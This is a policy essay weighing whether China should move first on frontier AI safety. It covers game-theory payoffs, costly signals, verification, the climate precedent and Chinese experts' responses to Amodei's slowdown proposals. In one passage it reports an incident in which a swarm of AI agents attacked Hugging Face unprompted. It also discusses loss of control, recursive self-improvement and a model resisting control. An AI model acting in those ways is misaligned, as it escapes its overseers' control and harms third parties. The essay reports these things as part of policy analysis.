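Fu writes that China's regulatory system aims to prevent systematic abuse of AI in the nuclear, biological, chemical and missile domains. TC260's voluntary framework fits that description much better than the binding tests for chatbots do, since those tests don't cover such weapons. China has shown that it can regulate AI early, which is an advantage, but it has not yet moved as quickly on the dangers that Zeng and Xue describe.

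### Good brakes let a driver go faster

The best-known Chinese argument that safety helps development comes from a politician, Ding Xuexiang (丁薛祥). He is the executive vice premier, one of the Party's top seven officials, and the head of its Central Science and Technology Commission. On January 21, 2025, he gave a speech in Davos that the foreign ministry published as *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (2025). According to China Daily (2025), he told Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, in reply to his questions that a driver on a fast road can't press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work.

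The argument for acting first would be that people and companies use a technology more readily when they trust it, and safeguards create trust, so a country that builds good safeguards will develop AI faster. It therefore loses nothing by starting before its rivals. Ding didn't spell out this last step, but it makes the argument unusually attractive, because China would benefit even if nobody followed.

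The argument works for ordinary product failures. A company that fears an AI agent will delete its business data won't install it, so a more reliable agent will sell better. The argument is much weaker when the victims aren't the customers. If a model can help a stranger make a pathogen, most honest users won't notice or care, and the developer gains little by removing the ability. Testing also takes time, and a developer who withholds a dangerous model gives up the income from it.

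Zeng allows that safety guardrails might affect a model's capabilities, but he says in China Daily that developers shouldn't lower them for that reason. He also thinks that the brakes for superintelligence don't exist yet. By Ding's analogy, a driver without brakes should stay off the accelerator. Zeng gives roughly the same advice, which is to "slow down a bit" and get safety right first.

The same image can support opposite policies. Officials generally use it to promise both speed and safety. At WAIC in July 2026, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that "gallops with both speed and stability". An essay by a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which Concordia AI summarised, rejects developing AI first and governing it later, but it also lists developing AI more slowly than other countries among the threats to national security. On that view, China should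 adopt safety measures only if they don't make it fall behind other countries.

Ding also said that China won't "engage in excessive international competition", according to the translation from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai (2025). Concordia AI translates the adjective as "reckless". This sounds like a promise of restraint, and Ding didn't make it conditional on American behaviour, so in form it is a commitment that China made first. But he didn't say what would count as excessive, so no one can check whether China keeps it.

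Ding warned that disorderly competition in AI could become a "gray rhino", a term for a likely danger that people neglect. Concordia AI considers this significant because top officials rarely apply the term to a particular risk, and earlier uses about finance were associated with government action. The financial precedent is suggestive but isn't strong evidence about AI. In any case, Ding's proposed remedy was a leading role for the UN.

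### Rules written without China won't suit China

Another argument is that China should help write the rules for AI because rules made by one country tend to suit that country. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, argued in China Daily in May 2026 that the United States leads in model evaluation systems and standards bodies as well as in models and chips, and is turning this lead into power over the rules. Cai says China won't accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone.

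This reason is about China's standing, though it is fair. Countries shape standards to their own advantage, and an American test could well treat a political or commercial difference as a safety problem. But the argument shows only that China should have a say in the rules, not that they should be strict or that China should follow them before others do.

Cai's first principle for cooperation is reciprocity, with each side acting because the other does, which is quite different from asking China to act first. The two countries would exchange incident reports and testing methods and agree on red lines for nuclear command, but neither could use safety evaluation as an excuse to inspect the other's model weights, training data or key engineering details. If Beijing took the same view, it could still invite foreigners to test how a Chinese model behaves, but it couldn't offer them much of the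 technical evidence they would need to check whether that behavior was misleading.

In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, a commentary in Singapore's Straits Times, Lim (2026) says that Beijing wants an equal role when countries set AI standards. Lim describes the government's aim as an outsider, but the description matches what Cai writes, and an equal role is much less than leadership.

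Chinese researchers often extend the argument to developing countries. Cai says these countries shouldn't be "mere rule-takers", and Xiao says that developing and developed countries should have an equal voice through the UN. Both are right that most countries have had little part in governing AI. But rules written by China might not suit Ethiopia or Brazil, whose interests differ from both China's and America's.

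Another safety argument, which neither Zeng nor Yao makes, is that many developing countries will depend on Chinese developers and regulators to test the models they use. These countries will use Chinese models because they are cheap and open, but few can test them thoroughly. That would give China a reason to strengthen its own testing now, and it would connect the help China offers abroad to the dangers that Zeng and Yao fear.

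### Safety and standing in the same text

Xue gives nearly every kind of reason in his interview. He divides the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control and broader effects on society. Loss of control concerns him most, and he says it has already begun to emerge. He insists that people must keep ultimate control of AI systems. He also describes the fear that recursive self-improvement would leave nobody able to tell how capable AI might become, and says that this "is a stage that must be avoided". These are all safety reasons, and an American or British researcher could give the same ones.

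Xue's case for China in particular to lead rests mostly on its standing. He cites China's sense of responsibility as a major country, its vision of a shared future for humanity and Xi's foresight. He also mentions commercial benefits, since Chinese companies could grow by building AI infrastructure in developing countries, and new uses invented abroad could improve AI in China.

The two sets of reasons don't support the same policy. Xue most fears runaway self-improvement, which could happen in a few laboratories in China and the United States. The leadership he describes consists largely of WAICO and help for countries that want to use AI, neither of which would make runaway self-improvement any less likely. When the interviewer asked whether a pause in frontier AI could work, Xue explained why people in the industry want one, but he didn't say whether it would work or whether China should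 be the first to stop.

Xue's remarks about the Party and its leader are weak evidence of his motives, because he was speaking to the Party's own newspaper and much of the praise came from the interviewer's questions. His remarks about losing control of AI are more informative, since the interview format did not require him to call it the most worrying risk.

Xiao's article *Beyond the AI race* (2026), published in China Daily in August and on the Tsinghua CISS website, combines the reasons differently, putting China's strength in AI and its vision for the technology before the risks. Xiao begins with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, as proof that China is now one of the world's leading AI powers. Xiao then contrasts two visions of AI. In one, countries treat it as a strategic asset and guard it with export controls and alliances. In the other, which Xiao identifies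 with China, it is a public good that countries share through open innovation and training. Xiao then turns to loss of control, cyberattacks, biological misuse and military instability, and concludes that no country can manage them alone.

Xiao therefore asks for cooperation rather than for China to act first. Xiao suggests that China and the United States discuss safety standards, crisis communication, risk evaluation, and confidence-building measures.

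It also leaves a conflict between its two themes unresolved. Open models give poorer countries access to AI, as Xiao says, but a company can't recall a model's weights once it has published them. If the model turns out to help with biological weapons, anyone can use it for that. Xiao doesn't discuss when China should not share a model, which a case for Chinese leadership on safety would need to cover.

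Zeng's interview mixes the two kinds of reason much less. His recommendation of the Global AI Governance Initiative to the rest of the world promotes China's standing, but it takes up only a few lines near the end. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on China having proposed anything. His is therefore the clearest safety case of the four, although he asks for global collaboration and an effective international institution rather than a first step by China.

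### Arguments that outsiders make on China's behalf

Some of the reasons that people attribute to China don't come from its researchers. Singer and colleagues infer that the government backed CnAISDA mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions of AI, while the experts who lead the association seem genuinely concerned about catastrophe. But the experts also care about things other than safety, as Xue's interview shows, and officials may care about safety too.

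*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more explicit case for Chinese action at home. The writer, who stresses that the opinion is personal, argues that the Party should make Chinese companies adopt frontier safety policies. One reason is that a global catastrophe would hurt Chinese people and China's rulers, so it is worth reducing the risk if that takes little effort or expense. The other is that Chinese leaders keep appealing for international cooperation on safety, but the writer doesn't expect American leaders to take these appeals seriously until Chinese companies follow the best international practice.

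The credibility argument does support going first, because the benefit comes from acting before there is an agreement. A speech requires almost no sacrifice, whereas a binding rule on DeepSeek or Alibaba requires one that other governments can see. The argument is also about standing, but it works only if China adopts real safety measures, so it avoids the gap in Xue's reasoning.

Brian Tse of Concordia AI makes a related argument, but directs it at the United States. His Time article, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, rejects the American excuse that regulating AI is pointless because China doesn't care about safety. Tse thinks China has already done enough to deserve a response. The LessWrong writer disagrees, at least about frontier companies. They differ partly over how much voluntary commitments and official speeches should count, and on that point the LessWrong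 writer has the better case, since neither is binding.

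## Would a first move by China change what other countries do?

A Chinese rule that keeps a dangerous Chinese model off the market protects people in China whatever other countries do. Whether it would also change American policy depends on why the United States isn't slowing down. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, sets out the reasoning he often hears from Americans:

1. America must slow AI development before somebody builds a machine that escapes human control.
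2. America can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. Therefore America can't slow down.

Politicians use the argument too. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that US House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China.

A first step by China would weaken the third premise, because it would be evidence that China will restrain itself. But it would influence only people who would slow down if China did. Chen reported that when reporters asked President Trump that month whether the industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Someone with that goal could treat Chinese restraint as a chance to get further ahead.

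### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration, not an estimate of anything. Suppose that the United States and China each choose between restraint and racing, and that the United States values the outcomes as follows (China's values are the mirror image):

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4 | 1 |
| **US races** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability the United States assigns to China restraining itself. American restraint is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p to the United States, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so restraint is better when p is above one half.

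If officials in Washington put p at 0.3, restraint is worth 1.9 and racing 2.3, so they race. If a visible Chinese step raises p to 0.7, restraint is worth 3.1 and racing 2.7, so they hold back, even if they like China no better than before.

If the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, which is always one more than restraint. The United States would then race even if it were certain that China would hold back. China's first step would not change the US choice, and China would end up with 1 instead of the 2 it would have had by racing.

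Game theorists call the original version a trust dilemma or stag hunt, and the second a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers disagree about which one describes AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because racing raises the risks of great-power war and loss of control even for the winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the same conclusion using payoffs of 5 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone. By contrast, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) sets out conditions under which the only stable outcome is for everyone to accelerate, although everyone would prefer coordinated restraint.

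The answer depends largely on which payoffs one chooses, so it is more useful to ask how bad a catastrophe must look before restraint makes sense. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give formulas for this threshold in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. They measure the harm from that disaster relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

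Take two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. The formulas then give three ranges:

- If the disaster costs less than about 1.6, both countries race whatever the other does.
- If it costs between about 1.6 and 8.9, each country pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects a race.
- If it costs more than about 8.9, both pause whatever the other does.

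A first move by China can change the outcome only in the middle range, between the two thresholds. If winning brings only 70% of the full advantage, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so less fear of catastrophe is enough to make countries hold back.

American beliefs about the prize therefore matter as much as beliefs about China. In July 2026 Trump said that whoever wins the AI race is "probably going to win, period", according to GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). Someone who believes that is in the version of the game with the 5.

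There are good reasons to doubt that AI could give a country permanent dominance. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real but that nuclear specialists struggle to see how AI could do this. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that even very advanced AI wouldn't allow a reliable disarming strike on a nuclear power. Nobody could test such a strike realistically, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably.

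This affects which first step China should choose. A promise to be careful can raise p but can't make winning the race look less attractive. If China published detailed evidence that one of its own models had resisted control, it could do both.

### What would make a first step believable?

Political scientists study this problem using the idea of costly signals. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, defines these as statements or actions that will cause the sender to lose something if it backs down. A government loses almost nothing by giving a speech, so one that planned to race could give the same speech.

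Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguishes signals by when the sender pays and whether it can avoid paying. Applied to China and AI, they might look like this:

- **Tying hands:** China pays only if it breaks its word, for example by losing face after a public pledge to test every frontier model.
- **Sunk costs:** China pays at once and can't get the money back, for example by building a licensing system.
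- **Installment costs:** China keeps paying in the future, for example for a permanent inspectorate.
- **Reducible costs:** China pays at once but recovers some of it by keeping its promise, for example by placing assets in escrow.

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of costly signal made a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs helped when the costs were low. Quek's earlier experiments, in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), found that people who received a sunk-cost signal didn't give way as the senders expected. Beijing could easily overestimate how much its sacrifices would impress Washington.

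In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that an upfront sacrifice wouldn't reassure rivals if AI could give a state overwhelming power, because an aggressive state would have even more to gain from looking harmless and would willingly make the same sacrifice. Promises are also weak, since a state with overwhelming power would care less about its reputation, and its leaders or their aims might change. Patell and Guest think restraint is easier to demonstrate when rivals are unsure that such power is possible at all. China is in this easier position, because few people expect it to gain overwhelming power soon.

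Cold War history suggests that a visible sacrifice by one country isn't enough to make others follow. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The halt delayed Soviet weapons work, and other countries could observe it because seismometers could detect large explosions. The Reagan administration wanted to keep testing and did, and the Soviet Union resumed its tests in 1987.

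In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev announced similar cuts about a week later, without a treaty. By then both governments feared that the weapons could fall into the wrong hands as the Soviet Union broke up. Bush's move succeeded largely because the Soviet government already wanted what it offered. The two versions of the worked example differ in roughly this way.

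Chinese researchers have proposed several steps that China could take alone. Three of them do rather differently on cost, visibility and difficulty of reversal:

| Step | Cost to China | Visibility abroad | Difficulty of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require tests for catastrophic risks before a model can launch | Medium: launches take longer | Medium: the rule is public, but the results may not be | Fairly high if it is in law |
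| Tell other governments about high-risk models and serious incidents | High: it reveals failures and capabilities | High for reports sent, none for those withheld | Low: reports can simply stop |
| Release open-weight models in stages | High for companies that rely on openness | Very high: anyone can check what they can download | Low: a company can publish at any time |

Mandatory tests are the best first step of the three, because their main weakness, unpublished results, is easy to fix. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review, citing Concordia AI, reported that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results alongside any release in the past year. Regulators could require publication. They could also make the rule more convincing by refusing to approve a commercially valuable Chinese model on safety grounds, which a government that only wanted to look careful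 probably wouldn't do.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed the reporting step, modelling it partly on the convention that requires countries to give early notice of nuclear accidents. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a line of communication for incidents involving superintelligence, according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. That line would be an obvious channel for the reports. One frank Chinese report would be informative, but a year without reports could mean either that nothing had happened or that China was hiding something.

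Other countries can easily see that a model's release is staged, but it is harder for them to tell why. A company might hold back the weights because they are dangerous or because it wants to charge for access. To show that danger was the reason, China would need to publish the test results that led to the decision.

These steps are more informative than most of the statements in MIRI's memo. In November 2024, for example, Xi agreed with President Biden that AI shouldn't control nuclear weapons. That was a sensible commitment, but foreigners have no practical way to check whether China's nuclear command system complies.

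### How China came to act on climate change

China has changed its position on a global risk before. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that China's leaders once saw climate limits as something foreigners wanted to impose, and began to act when they concluded that warming would hurt China.

In the 1980s and 1990s, China's main worry was finding enough energy for its factories. At peak times the country often needed 10 to 20 percent more electricity than its power stations could deliver, and some regions regularly lost power. China was a founding member of the UN's climate science panel in 1988, so it didn't officially deny the problem. But it repeatedly resisted binding limits in negotiations, on the grounds that industrialised countries had caused most past emissions and should bear more of the cost. President Hu Jintao still said in 2007 that developed countries should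 cut first and that developing countries' priority was economic growth. Some Chinese commentators went further and described a "low-carbon conspiracy", in which the West was using climate change to hold China back.

Chan dates the turning point to the mid-2000s, when twelve government agencies spent four years studying how climate change would affect China. Their National Assessment Report, published in 2006, found that climate change was already threatening ecosystems and food supplies, partly through worse droughts. In 2011 China made clean technology central to its five-year plan. Talk of a conspiracy then stopped, though Chan leaves open whether censorship contributed.

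Chan argues that a wish to import less oil and gas doesn't by itself explain why China is trying to move away from coal, which it has in abundance, or why it works so hard to cut emissions from steel, aluminium and cement.

Chan thinks Chinese leaders could come to take large-scale AI risks seriously in the same way, as a domestic priority and on their own terms. AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological threats and runaway systems would be reason enough, even if they didn't believe superintelligence was close. A natural first step would be an official multi-agency assessment of how these risks could harm China. It wouldn't need American cooperation, and Chinese officials would find it harder to dismiss than a warning from a Californian company.

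The parallel helps show how China might come to act, but it has limits. Hu gave his speech a year after the assessment came out, and the five-year plan followed four years after that. AI systems will change a great deal in that time. The agencies could also measure droughts that were already happening, whereas an AI assessment would have to rely partly on tests and small incidents.

China also had more to gain from acting alone on climate than it does on AI. It could sell solar panels and electric cars, but a company earns nothing from a dangerous model that it withholds. China emitted 11.9 billion of the roughly 38 billion tons of carbon dioxide released worldwide in 2023, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Six Things the Climate Movement Gets Wrong About China*. Any cut it makes directly reduces the harm from climate change, whereas its restraint on AI does nothing to prevent an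 accident in an American laboratory.

China's shift toward climate action did not keep the United States committed to it either. Trump took the country out of the Paris climate agreement for a second time and rescinded carbon dioxide standards for cars, as Noema's *Trump's Climate Denial Is A Gift To China* recounts. China's influence on other countries came mostly from making clean technology cheap. The closest equivalent in AI would be free, well-made safety tests and monitoring tools, which would make restraint less expensive for everyone who used them.

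### Does a country that is behind give up anything?

An American sceptic could reply that the country in second place always favours a slower race, because it gives up little by holding back and gains if the leader agrees to stop.

The economist Li Gan's model supports part of this objection. In the illustrative scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a follower six months behind the leader initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader and the rest from its own research. On these figures, if China promised to stop its own frontier research but went on absorbing American advances, it would at first keep about four-fifths of its progress, so a serious Chinese offer would have to cover copying as well.

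The same model also counts against the second premise of the American argument. A follower that depends so much on the leader slows down as it gets closer, so it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped completely. The United States could therefore pause briefly without losing its lead, though it would have less time to respond to later Chinese advances.

The objection also leaves out the fact that a follower who stops gives up its chance of overtaking. With a modest gap between the countries and the other settings as before, the formulas in Roussel and colleagues imply that the leader will match a pause once the harm from a disaster reaches about 0.4 times the value of a safe win, while the follower will do so only at about 2.8 times. The thresholds differ because only the leader can pause and still expect to win. So if China did hold back, that would be fairly strong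 evidence that it feared a catastrophe.

Nor is China behind in open-weight models, so limits on releasing them would cost it something that it already has.

China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes another option. When a new model passes a defined threshold above the current state of the art, its owner would give others time to strengthen their defences, and China would commit to doing the same if one of its models overtook America's. China would give up nothing today by making this promise, but it would be most tempted to break it once it took the lead. A Chinese law passed now would make breaking it harder.

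The article also argues that serious talks about control must wait until China's capabilities are comparable with America's, as talks with the Soviet Union did. Waiting that long would be dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. China's restraint would benefit the United States more by then, but it would also be much harder to police.

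### How much verification does a first step need?

Even when a promise demands a sacrifice from China, other countries have little reason to trust it if China can break it in secret. *The Tragedy of Productivity* points out that a company can copy a model's weights and train a new model covertly. According to Patell and Guest, outsiders would have to confirm both that the AI systems they know about are as harmless as the country claims and that it has no powerful systems they don't know about. To rule out hidden systems, they might have to track large amounts of computing power across the whole country.

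In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, arms-control specialists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for traditional arms control. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems visibly different from civilian ones, for example through distinct hardware. This might help with weapons, but it wouldn't do much about loss of control, since a civilian model could also escape.

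Verification is difficult, but it doesn't have to be perfect. In Gan's model, a mutual pause can hold while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the deal. Monitoring gets harder over time because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated could reach the frozen frontier sooner. In Gan's example, the time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years, and cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out a deal from the beginning.

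Those figures depend on assumed payoffs, but they suggest that making monitoring easier would be an unusually useful first step. China could do this by declaring its largest data centres or letting foreign experts try out hardware checks on a Chinese computing cluster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes verification central to its plan for a coalition led by the United States and China because the two don't trust each other. Inspectors would be much more likely to succeed with methods that engineers had already tried in both countries.

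Smaller steps need less verification. In the worked example, a country that restrains itself alone gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get by racing. If American officials only match China's safety tests, they lose much less if China lets them down. Suppose they get 1.8 in that case and the other payoffs stay the same. Restraint is then the better choice whenever p is above one sixth, instead of one half. In practice, the gains from such a small step would also be smaller, so the threshold wouldn't fall that far.

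In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes a strategy of modest steps that he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer, whatever the other does, because it considers this essential to its national security. Officials and researchers from both countries would meet to share ways of detecting dangerous capabilities. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Sheehan thinks Americans should want even their adversaries to use it.

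The talks would also let each side judge how much thought the other had given to a risk, which is hard to fake in a long technical conversation. Sheehan rejects any deal that trades American chips for more Chinese action on safety, because he doesn't think a half-hearted concession would produce real safety work.

This avoids most of the verification problem, but it can't produce a pause, because a country that stops frontier development needs to know whether its rival has stopped too. Sheehan accepts that his approach may prove insufficient. A Chinese first step could plausibly lead the United States to exchange test methods or incident reports, but it is unlikely to lead to a halt. The September summit fits that expectation. According to Lee, the two governments agreed on a dialogue as well as the incident channel, but neither agreed to slow down, and Trump said afterwards that he still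 intended to outpace China.

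## Why do many Chinese experts reject American calls to slow down?

The best-known American call for slower AI development came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on September 12, 2026. He urged AI developers to improve their models more slowly and urged Washington to slow China down. Most of the Chinese experts whom state media quoted that week focused on the second request, and many used it to dismiss the first.

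### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI has advanced much faster because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. And in an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, though nobody had told them to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. His plan has three steps:

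1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", bearing in mind how hard it is to verify compliance.

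Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

China affects both the second and third steps. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) explains that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the length of the American lead over "CCP-associated projects" (those linked to the Chinese Communist Party). In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. He expects the Chinese projects to run alignment risks (the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend) that American companies "are carefully preventing". Even if China avoided those risks, he writes, it could dominate democracies militarily. The remark about American care is hard to reconcile with the rest of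 the essay, which describes the OpenAI incident and reports milder ones across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Under Amodei's proposals, China would join a slowdown while the United States kept restricting Chinese access to chips. Amodei asks the US government not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. He also wants it to stop smuggling and remote access to data centres outside China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), and to curb distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his hope that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Amodei's essay also raises the idea of talks with China like the Cold War negotiations on strategic arms, as 阿波罗新闻网's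 *他存心置北京于死地* (2026) reported.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied within hours that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would take similar steps. On September 14, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Guo called for open and inclusive development but didn't say whether AI should slow down.

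Stan also reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof of American "technological hegemony", but this seems to be a mistake. According to the Global Times article that Stan cites, the ministry was responding to American accusations about distillation, some days before the essay came out.

### Eleven experts in four articles

The Global Times, a nationalist tabloid that belongs to the Party's main newspaper group, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). 北京日报's *瞄准中国AI！美国"科技右翼"端出冷战剧本* (2026), published on September 13, had already used the same phrase in its headline. Over the next few days, the Global Times published four articles that quoted 11 Chinese experts in total. All 11 criticised Amodei or American policy, and none supported slowing down.

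This unanimity is weak evidence of what Chinese experts think. A Party newspaper chose the experts, who knew what kind of paper they were talking to, and other outlets repeated the same lines. Most of the 11 study telecoms, trade or international relations, and they don't include Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi or Zhou Bowen. The articles do show which arguments the state is happy to spread, and those arguments can still be good.

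Remarks that don't fit the official line are more informative. Hu Xijin (胡锡进), a former editor of the Global Times, attacked the plan on September 14 in *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026), calling it a cage for Chinese AI in the title. But he began by saying that some people in technology circles had followed Amodei's reasoning and saw the proposal as a way to protect humanity. He said he respected them and accepted that Amodei really wanted to reduce the risk. These concessions don't help his case, so they are fairly credible, though he doesn't name these people or say how many there are.

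Researchers also face pressure in their personal writing. On September 13, Liu Shengyu (刘胜与), a researcher at DeepSeek, published a post on his personal blog about living alongside superhuman AI. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu broke off while describing a hopeful communist future because he worried that the passage wouldn't get past the censors. A researcher who agreed with an American executive about slowing Chinese AI would probably be even more hesitant to say so.

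### The Hong Kong forum

The most senior Chinese critics spoke on December 2 at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held the forum with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. Two days earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) had proposed principles for American legislation, including speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Altman had also published an essay, and both executives said their companies had slowed their internal work.

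The South China Morning Post published the original report of the discussion on December 3. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) and the other English accounts rely on it, so they don't confirm it independently.

Gao Wen, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, said that "development is paramount." *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as opposing restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another". Gao wanted regulators to make AI systems trustworthy and, if they restricted anything, to restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

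*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) also describes the views of Gong Ke (龚克), who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy. Gong said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, which has strict safety rules and still innovates. He wanted governments to make incident reporting mandatory, and wanted China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report to each other.

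Xue Lan, the moderator, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it. The panellists reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement, so they did not dismiss Amodei's main worry as unrealistic.

Kanchwala's headline calls the speakers "Chinese leaders", which overstates their position. Gao, for example, sits on a national advisory committee on AI.

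### Would a slowdown fix the American lead?

Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that AI governance shouldn't become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". Whether a slowdown would do this depends on who slows down and how.

Hu puts Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones. If the gap is six months and both countries halve their speed, China would need 12 months instead of six to reach today's American level, so it would stay behind for twice as long. If only the United States halved its speed, China would catch up after 12 months. The objection that a slowdown would keep China behind for longer is therefore right if both countries slow down equally, but wrong if only the United States does. Leavy (2026) makes the opposite complaint in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

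Amodei's plan fits neither case, because American companies would slow down within their lead while export controls held China back. Amodei would want both because the lead Hu estimates, three to six months, is too short to give American companies the extra year or two he would like. They need either a longer lead or an agreement with China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks many years of slowdown are necessary and that this probably requires an international deal.

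In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) tries to reassure Americans that they can slow down safely. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI does more of the research. A Chinese reader could take this as confirmation that America would keep its advantage throughout a slowdown. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) accepts that China won't sign a deal that leaves it permanently second, and concludes that Washington must be ready to threaten China's trade.

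If countries agreed to limit how capable models may become, rather than how fast they are developed, the follower could catch up to the leader at the agreed level, as it does in Li Gan's model. The Chinese objection doesn't apply to such a limit, but American officials who want to stay ahead would probably object to it.

Some of the experts go further and say that the only purpose of these calls is to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, and Li Yong, a trade researcher, told Qi that American companies that want to slow down and American politicians who refuse share the aim of keeping China behind. Amodei says openly that he wants to keep China behind, so they are right about part of his motive. But if slowing down were mainly a way to contain China, the politicians most determined to stay ahead would probably support it. Instead, they oppose it because they think China would benefit.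 Ma also predicted that no company would really slow down, a separate claim that outsiders can check.

### Do the companies gain from it?

Good evidence supports the suspicion that these calls have commercial motives. According to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Amodei's essay appeared the day after reports that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public. The company had also signed contracts for computing power, including one worth $45 billion with the data-centre company Nscale and more than $100 billion in commitments to Amazon. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, said a slowdown would turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for other companies. Liu Dian of Fudan University said large companies can afford audits and safety tests that would cripple smaller ones.

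Xiao Qian, who has written about existential risk, pointed to competition from Chinese open-source models, which are much cheaper than Anthropic's. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, said that once people believe a company's technology will decide the future of civilisation, the company looks like "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises.

Americans make the same complaint. In *Okay, But* Who *Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) remarks that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay the share sale. Karpf argues that the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself and that outside monitors have little effect unless the government backs them with penalties. But Karpf is arguing for stronger rules, while Gao and Gong were arguing against a general slowdown.

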